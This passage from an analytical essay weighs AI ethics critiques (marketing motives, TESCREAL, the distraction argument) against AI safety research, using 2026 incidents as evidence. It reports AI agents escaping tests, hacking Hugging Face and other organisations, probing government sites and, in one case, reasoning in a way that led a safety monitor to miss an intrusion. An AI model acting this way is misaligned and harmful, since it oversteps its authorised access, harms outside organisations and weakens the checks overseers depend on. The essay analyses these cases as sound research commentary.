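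Gebru reads the warnings as implying that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She finds the same message in open letters from 2015 and 2023. She also recalls asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI and not climate change. By her account, he answered that climate change would not kill everyone, but AI could.

The case for a commercial motive is fairly good. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reported that both companies called for a global slowdown in June, and released new flagship models and filed for share offerings in the same fortnight. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay asking companies to improve their most advanced models more slowly. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026)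 noted that Anthropic had agreed to buy $517 billion of computing in the eleven months to August. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told CNBC that a genuine slowdown would mean no share offering, no more computing and no more training, and "that's not what they're saying".

Luria's test is too strict, though. A company may sincerely want everyone to slow down but refuse to stop alone because it expects its competitors to continue. Someone who favours higher taxes isn't a hypocrite for paying only what the law requires. But such a company will keep doing what it would do if its warnings were insincere, so outsiders have to look for actions that put it at a disadvantage.

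### What OpenAI's pauses cost

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training twice in 2026 and delayed a new model.

| Decision | What came before it | What stopped | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause, announced 18 August | Agents broke out of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face and four other services | Some training; the largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold afterwards | Smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers |
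| Pause from 20 September to 1 October | Agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites, and a research model gained limited internet access | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Sales of existing products |
| Delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, announced 28 September | OpenAI's researchers raised security concerns | The release | Preparations for the next day's developers' conference |

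The details of the August pause come from Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and the dates of the second pause come from OpenAI's November account, "Managing frontier AI risk".

The government incidents were real but minor. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that agents found developer keys for a Department of Education system but collected only public data. Other agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. The Commission said they had accessed only public information. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again.

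In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

Together the two pauses lasted about 26 days, or 7 percent of a year. That is a significant loss of time when competitors release models every few months, but OpenAI protected its current revenue by continuing to serve customers. Delaying a finished model probably cost more, because OpenAI gave up sales during the delay. OpenAI also had other reasons to act. Its software had just broken into other people's computers, so it had to think about lawsuits and regulators, and the delay came a day before AI executives met President Trump. The pauses are therefore good evidence that OpenAI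 was worried about controlling its agents, but only weak evidence that its leaders fear extinction.

### What would count against the marketing claim

Gebru treats both pursuing a share offering and postponing one as signs that a company's warnings are marketing. Anthropic went ahead with its offering, while Altman said in September that one would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI and put it off until at least 2027. These decisions can't both be evidence of marketing. If a company is more likely to sell shares when its warnings are marketing than when they are sincere, then seeing it postpone a sale makes marketing less likely.

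If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.5, a sale multiplies the odds that the marketing claim is true by 1.6, and a postponement multiplies them by 0.4. Whenever one outcome supports the claim, the other must count against it, and neither changes the odds if *p* and *q* are equal.

Gebru's argument could still hold, because OpenAI was losing much more money than Anthropic. It therefore had a financial reason to keep its accounts private for longer, and safety would have been a respectable excuse. This claim is specific to OpenAI, and the company's messages to its bankers could confirm or refute it.

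Other kinds of evidence could also help to decide the question:

| Evidence | Would support the marketing claim | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages | Staff discuss how a warning will help sales or the share price | Executives express the same fear where no customer can hear it |
| Spending | Orders for chips keep growing after the warning | The company cancels orders or gives up capacity |
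| Releases | The supposedly dangerous model soon goes on sale | The company holds back a profitable model for a long time |
| Market reaction | Customers and investors pay more after a warning | Warnings drive them away |

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk in a private email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman had no AI product to sell at the time, so the email counts against the idea that executives invented the worry to promote chatbots, as does Musk's answer to Gebru that same year. But the email fits Gebru's other suggestion well, because Altman went straight from the danger of AI to who should control it.

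Anthropic's spending commitments have only grown since its warnings, which supports Gebru. Market evidence is mixed. On the first trading day after Amodei's essay, Nvidia's shares fell more than 3 percent while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, explained that investors were separating companies that need endless spending on AI from those that could profit by cutting it. Investors seem to have read the essay as a threat to spending, whereas an advertisement for powerful AI should have helped Nvidia, which sells the chips. One day's prices can't prove much, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a public share price. Hoffman and Goswami (2026), in *How do you price the end of the world?*, treated the fear of extinction as a possible risk factor for the two companies' share offerings, which would be unusual for a sales pitch.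 Still, Anthropic raised a record sum two months later, so the warnings can't have frightened investors much.

The marketing claim is hardest to apply to warnings from employees. Coxon said that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent and admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A company might advertise its product as dangerously powerful, but it would be unlikely to add that nobody there knows how to control it. In November, Axios reported in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop.

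These employees may be sincere but mistaken. People who think AI will be extraordinarily powerful are more likely to apply for jobs at Anthropic, which partly explains why its employees share that belief. A critic who accepts their sincerity needs to explain where the belief came from, and Gebru attributes it to ideology.

### The TESCREAL paper

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres set out that answer in "The TESCREAL bundle", which the journal *First Monday* published in April 2024. Torres had once been a longtermist. Their acronym covers seven overlapping movements:

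| Letters | Movement | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | People should use technology to go beyond the limits of human bodies and minds |
| E | Extropianism | A libertarian version of transhumanism from the late 1980s, keen on life extension |
| S | Singularitarianism | Machines will surpass humans and transform the world, and people should help this go well |
| C | Cosmism (its modern form) | Humans will merge with machines and spread through space |
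| R | Rationalism | The community around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, which aims to reason better and worries about AI |
| EA | Effective altruism | People should use evidence and argument to do as much good as they can |
| L | Longtermism | Protecting the very long-term future is a moral priority |

Torres said at an event recorded in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that the acronym began as a convenience, because the same people kept turning up in several movements and listing every connection made the draft unmanageable. Bostrom is a typical case, as a prominent transhumanist and one of the founders of longtermism. Gebru said her own interest was mainly in eugenics.

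The historical argument starts with Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human population through breeding. Governments later used eugenic ideas to justify forced sterilisation. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres call this period the first wave of eugenics and describe transhumanism as part of a second wave, which relies on new technology and individual choice but keeps the goal of producing superior people. They argue that the later movements inherited this goal, along with a habit of ranking people by intelligence. In the 1990s, for example, Bostrom sent a racist email about intelligence to an extropian mailing list, for which he apologised in 2023.

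Gebru and Torres then point out that members of these movements, or sympathisers, helped to found or fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that those who promise utopia and those who warn of extinction belong to the same tradition, because both believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will decide humanity's future. They conclude that developers should stop trying to build AGI and instead build systems with a defined purpose, because nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

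That last argument doesn't depend on the connection to Galton. Engineers need to know what a system is for before they can test it, as the failures of benchmarks and hospital alarms have shown. The argument also connects ethics research to safety research, because safety researchers have the same trouble proving that a very general agent will behave well everywhere.

### Grouping people and judging ideas by their origin

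The acronym groups people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the development of advanced AI, while accelerationists want nothing to slow it down. Many effective altruists donate money for malaria nets and have no interest in colonising space. In 2023, Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist who favours public health care and strong regulation, objected that Torres's account left out people like Hughes and resembled a conspiracy theory. The writer Ozy Brennan made a related objection to the grouping in *Asterisk* magazine in 2024.

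The overlaps that Gebru and Torres point to are real. Shared friends, offices and donors help to explain how an idea reached a company's founders, but they don't show that everyone involved believes the same thing. Google paid for FAccT for several years, for example, but that doesn't mean the researchers who met there shared Google's aims. Policymakers mainly want to know what people will do about AI, and they can't predict that from a label that covers both Yudkowsky and his accelerationist opponents.

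Rejecting a claim because of its origin is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Galton also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression, which researchers now use to detect racial bias. Similarly, the claim that an AI agent might resist being switched off could be true whoever first proposed it, and researchers can test it in experiments with agents.

An argument's origins matter when it relies on its author's values. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential, so its implications depend on what he counts as potential. If it includes trillions of digital people in space, then a tiny chance of losing it can outweigh any harm to people alive today. Gebru and Torres are right to be suspicious of that reasoning.

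But the probability in a warning determines whether it relies on longtermism. About 8.3 billion people are alive. Hubinger's figure of 10 percent implies an expected 830 million deaths among them, so anyone who believed it would have reason to act without counting future people. At one in a million, the expected number is 8,300, fewer than die on the world's roads in three days, and only counting future generations could make preventing AI extinction a higher priority than road safety. The dispute over ideology is therefore largely a dispute over how likely extinction is.

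Concern about extinction extends well beyond these movements. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered deep learning, came to the subject from computer science. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5 percent. Most people who received the survey did not answer, and experts in building AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting its effects. But ideology alone doesn't easily explain so many worried answers from people at ordinary university and company laboratories.

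### The 2023 pause letter and the reply

The argument about distraction became heated in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published its open letter asking for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter's first footnote cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper as evidence of risk.

Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major replied within days. They wrote that the letter ignored worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They argued that these harms were already happening and resulted from decisions by people and companies, whereas the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds" made the machines seem responsible. They asked for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and label synthetic media.

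The two sides' demands overlapped more than their tone suggests. The pause letter also raised questions about propaganda and job losses, and called for watermarks on synthetic media, auditing, and liability for harm caused by AI. Its supporters could reasonably say that critics had overlooked this. But the request that made headlines, a pause based on how powerful a system was, would have done nothing for a data worker in Nairobi or someone the police had misidentified.

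That May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, said that societies can manage several risks at once and that it would be reckless to ignore present harms. In June, Whittaker called the wave of warnings a "ghost story" used to hijack attention. Neither Hendrycks nor Whittaker had much evidence at that point about how the warnings would affect public attention.

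### The argument in premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction argument from articles and interviews:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies turn the discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI in their proposals.
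2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms of AI today.
3. Therefore it distracts from dealing with those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to dispute one of them. Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth than warnings of extinction. They also deny that extra investment must be a distraction, since some of it could pay for work on present harms. The claim that executives dominate is also open to question, because academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the May 2023 statement too. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, has a stake in the answer because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, but the objections are sound.

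The argument that attention to extinction distracts from biased software also depends on an unstated premise, that people would otherwise have given that attention to biased software. They might instead have given it to something unrelated to AI.

The industry doesn't agree about extinction warnings either. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said in 2023 that speculation about the future should not crowd out current problems, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, said much the same. Some executives can use the distraction argument to avoid rules about catastrophic risk, just as others can use extinction warnings to avoid rules about copyright. Clegg's use of the distraction argument makes it hard to argue that extinction warnings serve the whole industry, though it doesn't make the distraction argument wrong.

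### What warnings do to people's worries

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether extinction warnings make people less concerned about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards. The participants lived in the United States and Britain, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

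Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger. Others read about its present effects on society, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its possible benefits. They all then answered questions about how much various risks concerned them. If warnings of catastrophe distract people, those who read them should have worried less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than the other participants did.

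Catastrophic headlines made study participants more concerned about catastrophe but didn't reduce their concern about immediate harms. Participants worried more about the immediate harms, whatever they had read. That difference may partly reflect how likely they thought each danger was, since a person can consider extinction much less likely than job losses but also much worse.

The study was large enough that it would probably have detected even a fairly small drop in concern. In an experiment of roughly its size, with 1,000 people in each of two groups, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 0.09 standard deviations. But participants answered right after reading a few headlines, and years of news coverage might affect people differently. Most participants had probably also heard warnings about AI before they took part.

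Narayanan, who had made the distraction argument, praised the study and wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also distinguished individuals' opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi measured, from campaigners' influence on policy, and thought that distraction had not happened in policy either.

He was right to separate them, because someone filling in a survey can rate ten dangers as very serious, but a foundation can't give the same million dollars to two groups, and a legislature has a limited number of days for hearings. Extinction warnings could therefore draw money, news coverage and hearings away from other problems even if no individual's worries changed.

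### Money, searches and laws

If extinction warnings drew money away from work on present harms, the spring of 2023 should have been a bad time to raise it. The Ford Foundation's grants suggest otherwise:

| Recipient | Ford grant in 2021 | Ford grant in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| DAIR | $1.0 million over three years | $1.1 million over two years |
| Algorithmic Justice League, founded by Buolamwini | $0.57 million over five years | $1.33 million over three years |

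Ford's annual support for DAIR rose by about two-thirds, and its annual support for the Algorithmic Justice League nearly quadrupled. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms and the public interest. However, foundations plan grants months ahead, and nobody can know whether the critics would have received even more without the extinction debate.

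Evidence about public attention supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Average Google search interest in algorithmic bias, copyright and the AI Now Institute was higher after the warnings of spring 2023 than in the months before. Interest in autonomous weapons was lower, and interest in Bender hardly changed. ChatGPT was drawing people to every subject connected with AI in those months, so the warnings could have diverted some attention from bias even though interest in it rose. Searches also reflect what readers wanted to know, which can differ from what editors put on the front page.

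Governments dealt with both kinds of risk. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and workers' rights as well as tests for dangerous abilities, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, privacy, workers' rights and election interference. In 2025 California passed SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and a separate law on companion chatbots, meant mainly to protect children and people at risk of suicide.

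The critics' best example is Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risks covered subjects connected to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. This division of labour is reasonable if those bodies do the work, but the summit still gave world leaders and the press an agenda mostly about extinction.

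A shared agenda can also fail as a whole. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, including its provisions on both discrimination and dangerous models. Condon reported in September 2026 that Trump considered fears about AI overblown, even after months of warnings from the companies themselves. Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

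## How methods and aims differ from AI safety research

Many researchers who dismiss extinction warnings want governments to restrain AI companies, as do many who issue them. The two groups differ over what to study, what counts as evidence and which rules would help. The table gives the usual position in each field.

| | Critical AI ethics research | AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Object of study | Companies, their products and the people those products affect | The behaviour of models and agents |
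| Evidence | Audits, company documents, interviews and physical measurements | Experiments on models, inspection of their internal computations, formal arguments and forecasts |
| Future systems | Doubtful until someone builds them | A reason to prepare now |
| Who is owed protection | First, the people who already carry the heaviest burdens | As many people as possible, often including future generations |
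| Preferred remedy | Liability, labour rights, refusal and antitrust | Capability thresholds, technical safeguards and pauses |

Ethics researchers usually start with a company's decision and trace it to the people it affects, while safety researchers usually start with a model and try to predict what it will do. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the wording of papers from the two fields, injustice and facial recognition came up only in ethics papers, and backdoor attacks and catastrophic risks only in safety papers. The two fields sometimes study the same thing for different reasons. For example, ethics researchers want explanations of automated decisions so that someone turned down by a bank can challenge the result, while safety researchers want to know which internal computations produced an output so that they can monitor or change those computations.

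Safety researchers learn a lot about a model from controlled experiments, but less about what happens in a hospital or an office. Ethics researchers use documents and interviews from real workplaces, where they can seldom run experiments. There are many exceptions, including the ethics study *Gender Shades*, which was a controlled test. Both fields distrust benchmarks. Few papers in either field dealt seriously with the other, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that about three quarters of those that did, on each side, discussed what evidence a safety claim needs.

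Safety researchers study AI systems before anyone has built them, because a very capable agent might leave people no chance to correct a mistake. Ethics researchers reply that nobody can check claims about systems that don't exist, and that companies profit from such claims. The two fields overlap, however. The ethics paper "Stochastic Parrots" predicted in 2021 that extremists would use language models to invent recruits, and many safety researchers study jailbreaks, the prompts that get around a current chatbot's restrictions.

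The disagreement over whom to protect narrows when experts rank particular dangers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in three rounds, showing them one another's reasons between rounds. On average, the experts gave five risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, even with reasonable precautions: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. Ethics researchers have worked on the last three for years. The percentages are averages of opinions, and a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, which is far less severe than extinction. The experts also judged users and the public most vulnerable, and developers and governments most responsible, which is close to what ethics critics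 have long argued.

Each field's preferred remedies depend on what it sees as the cause of harm. A court can make a company pay for a bad decision, but when a model does something its developer tried to prevent, someone also has to find out why. In 2026, both fields tried to explain the same events.

### The intrusions of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weak software when the models escaped the test and attacked Hugging Face. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Observers told him the incident was the first real case of the loss of control researchers had long worried about.

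Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. At first the company considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models. In September, after a longer investigation that found a fourth incident, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and called the behaviour misaligned. It identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it pursues a task even when this could do harm.

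All four incidents happened in tests from one outside contractor. The instructions said there was no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left one open. Anthropic tried to separate the effect of the mistake from the effect of the model by restarting models from points in the original records, altering the evidence they saw and comparing what they did next. Stronger signs that the systems were real led Claude Mythos 5 to write more about possible harm but hardly changed its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, which had already described its target as a real company, became much less likely to continue when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

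Gebru and Bender's September column attributed the incidents to ordinary security failures. Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee, said the same of the Hugging Face attack in an interview carried by the AI Now Institute, blaming the company for "sidelining very basic engineering practices". Gebru told GovTech that companies were "turning one's bad practices into marketing material". A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are looking into OpenAI. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that if they concentrate on the model's behaviour and neglect management's decisions, they could end up preparing the company's legal defence.

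Each explanation covers facts that the other leaves out.

| What Anthropic found | Does the company's conduct explain it? | Does the model's behaviour explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| All four incidents happened in tests from the same contractor | Yes, because the tests were wrongly connected to the internet | No |
| In a simulated repeat, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent | No, because every model faced the same test | Yes |
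| Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had described as real | Partly, because the instructions did not say which systems were off limits | Partly, because it did not check whether it had permission |
| Testing before release gave no warning | Yes, because Anthropic had never tried an exercise of this kind | Partly, because behaviour in one test is a poor guide to behaviour in another |

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Its experiments also show that a different model in the same situation would have done less damage. These findings are compatible, because an accident can have two causes and removing either one may prevent it. TechSpot quotes the company conceding a "failure of operational security" and acknowledging that the models are not "perfectly aligned".

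A fifth case makes the network mistake look less important. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Customers give AI agents internet access every day, so isolating models cannot fully solve the problem, although released models have safeguards that the tested ones lacked.

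A finding of misalignment also does not necessarily help a company in court. Negligence depends on what a careful company would have foreseen, and Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in earlier reports on its models. A company that knows its model can be reckless has more reason to check the network before telling the model to attack something. Nguyen and colleagues' warning therefore applies only to investigators who examine the model's behaviour without asking what the company already knew about it.

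Part of the dispute is about words. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the security professor Alan Woodward says of OpenAI's agent, "It's not gone rogue", and explains that it cheated to do what it was asked. Safety researchers have studied this kind of cheating since "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016, and they call it misalignment without implying rebellion. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide what they had done.

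Anthropic was investigating its own product, and it is cautious about how far results from a simulation apply to the real world. It has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to its records and staff for a separate investigation. Gebru and Bender had no such access. They could judge the security failures from what the companies published, but they had little basis for ruling out a fault in the models.

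### Hazards, context and accountable operators

Khlaaf's complaint comes from safety engineering, the discipline used to certify aircraft and nuclear plants. Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe brought a similar view to AI in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited", first presented in 2020. They examined real accidents and argued that the 2016 paper's vocabulary, which concerns systems that depart from their designers' intentions, leaves out much of what goes wrong when an organisation installs and runs a system. In a 2023 paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf proposed that AI developers borrow a concept from self-driving cars, the "operational design domain", which defines the conditions in which a system is supposed to work.

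A safety engineer would go through roughly these steps:

1. Specify the use, the users and the surroundings.
2. List the hazards, meaning states of the whole system, people included, that could lead to harm.
3. Decide how likely and how severe each harm could be, and how much risk is tolerable.
4. Add safeguards, and name the person or organisation responsible for each.
5. Repeat the analysis whenever the use changes.

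In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Testing the software could have revealed this flaw, but not that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, or that it had cut the crew from two people to one, who was looking at a phone. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company, the kind of outcome step 4 is meant to prevent.

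Testing can also miss rare failures. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found intrusions in six, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 runs would have a 96 percent chance of finding none, and Anthropic would have needed about 70,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The rate depends as much on the test setup, including how often the network was open, as on the models. An engineer could have identified the hazard without running any tests by asking in advance what would happen if the isolation failed.

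Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, "AI safety is not a model property", that a model writing a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from phishing, because the difference depends on facts outside the text. They concluded that protection often has to come from defences such as email filters.

The engineering approach also has a gap, because an AI model, unlike a faulty brake, may work around the checks on it. When Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the intrusions, one type missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as unreal. Hazard analysis can include a component that defeats its own safeguards, as security engineers already assume human attackers will, but somebody has to find out how and when the component does this. Safety researchers design experiments to answer that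 question.

OpenAI has moved somewhat closer to the engineers' approach. The company introduced safety cases in its November 2026 account, "Managing frontier AI risk", and said it would require a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. OpenAI also described measures outside the model, such as training without live internet access and a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

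These changes address much of Khlaaf's criticism about basic practice, but they don't resolve the problem of context. Under the British defence ministry's standard definition, a safety case must show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". A chatbot with more than a billion users has no single application, so OpenAI would have to write separate cases for major uses or restrict what the product may do.

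Accountability also differs. An offshore operator writes its own safety case, but a government regulator has to accept it before the platform can operate. Even outside approval can fail if everyone assumes the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died, although contractors had completed a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers because people treated it as paperwork for an aircraft they already believed was safe.

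### Who works with whom

Researchers have tried to measure how separate the two fields are in two studies. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. Counting only authors with at least two papers, they found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. If the groups were equal in size and people chose collaborators at random, the figure would be about half.

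Roytburg and Miller also found that links between the fields depend on few people. The best-connected 5 percent of authors were on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors from one field to the other. (In their abstract, they attribute these links to 5 percent of papers, but their results count authors.) When the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent, so most of the concentration comes from a few people writing papers with a great many others, which is common in science.

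There is better evidence that the two fields are separate. Among pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9 percent were connected within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5 percent when the field labels were assigned at random. But only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers were connected, so ethics researchers were no closer to one another than to safety researchers.

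The keywords are the weak part of the method. In a trial on 225 papers, they matched 91 percent of safety papers and 80 percent of ethics papers, but they also matched 41 percent of the papers that weren't about safety and 56 percent of those that weren't about ethics. The language model removed many of these errors, and people agreed with more than nine in ten of its decisions. But the keywords still determined which field a paper counted towards. "Explainability" was on the safety list, for example, so a paper about explaining decisions to welfare claimants could count partly as safety research.

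Papers that co-authors write together also help determine both of their labels. When two people write a safety paper together, both move towards the safety label, which raises the share of collaborations within a field. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this. The two communities also don't appear to be fully separate, since 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had matched terms from both lists.

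Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined whether AI ethics and AI safety papers discuss the other field. They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, read 3,555 papers and score each from 1 to 4 on how seriously it dealt with the other field's positions and on how far it combined the two fields' concerns. They found that 95.4 percent of the papers scored low (below 3) on both. Of the other 163, 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them in depth, and 32 were confrontational.

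Of the 3,555 papers in the study, only 32 were confrontational, and ethics researchers wrote 26 of those. One example the study cites is "The Fallacy of AI Functionality", which treated fears of losing control of AI as another case of believing marketing claims. The study didn't include social media or the forums where much of the quarrel takes place.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the largest group "disengagement" and define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores cannot show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper about noisy sensor data may leave out racial bias because racial bias is irrelevant to its subject. The study also makes no comparison with other neighbouring fields, such as economics and sociology, so it is unclear whether 95.4 percent is unusual.

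People need to check a language model's labels, and here the check was only partly independent. The two researchers scored 272 papers themselves and measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was initially 0.48 for the first scale and 0.38 for the second. The researchers then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own score if the reasons persuaded them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. Some of that increase shows that the model's reasons were persuasive, rather than that its labels matched independent human scores.

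The researchers checked only 100 papers from the disengaged group. Even if all 100 were labeled correctly, the usual statistical rule implies that up to about 3 percent of the group could be mislabeled. That would be roughly 100 papers, which is large compared with the 163 in the other three groups.

The study found that the papers connecting the two fields in depth mostly concerned values, such as whose preferences a model should learn. None of the 59 dealt with robustness against attack. AI agents broke into companies over the summer, so joint work on security would be more useful than another paper on shared values.

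### Shared conclusions about autonomous agents

In February 2025, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli published "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed". They ranked systems by how much control people give up, from a program whose output a person reads to one that writes and runs its own code without human limits. They argued that risks to people grow at each level, because a system acts on its wrong answers and builds later steps on them, while many of the benefits don't require the highest level. They cited a 1980 false alarm in which American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people caught the error by checking other sources.

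All four worked at Hugging Face when they wrote the paper, and OpenAI's agents entered that company's systems 17 months later. Many safety researchers share their conclusion, but the four reached it by asking how autonomy would affect privacy, fairness and security as well as physical safety, and their reasoning didn't depend on superintelligence. In practice, it is hard to decide which systems a ban should cover. A ban on only "full" autonomy might miss systems like those in Anthropic's test runs, which each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours without a person stepping in, because the company had assigned the task and could read the record.

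Narayanan and Kapoor's exchange with the "AI 2027" team began from a much wider disagreement. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products that use it, and the slow process of organisations adapting. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, which would give societies time to respond. They therefore favour resilience, meaning overlapping defences that still work if one model misbehaves, over trying to keep powerful models in few hands.

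"AI 2027", a scenario published the same month by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes AI agents that automate AI research within a few years. In one of its two endings, humanity dies. The central disagreement is whether the pace of change depends on how quickly customers adopt AI. If a company can use AI to build better AI inside its own data centres, it doesn't have to wait for hospitals or factories to reorganise.

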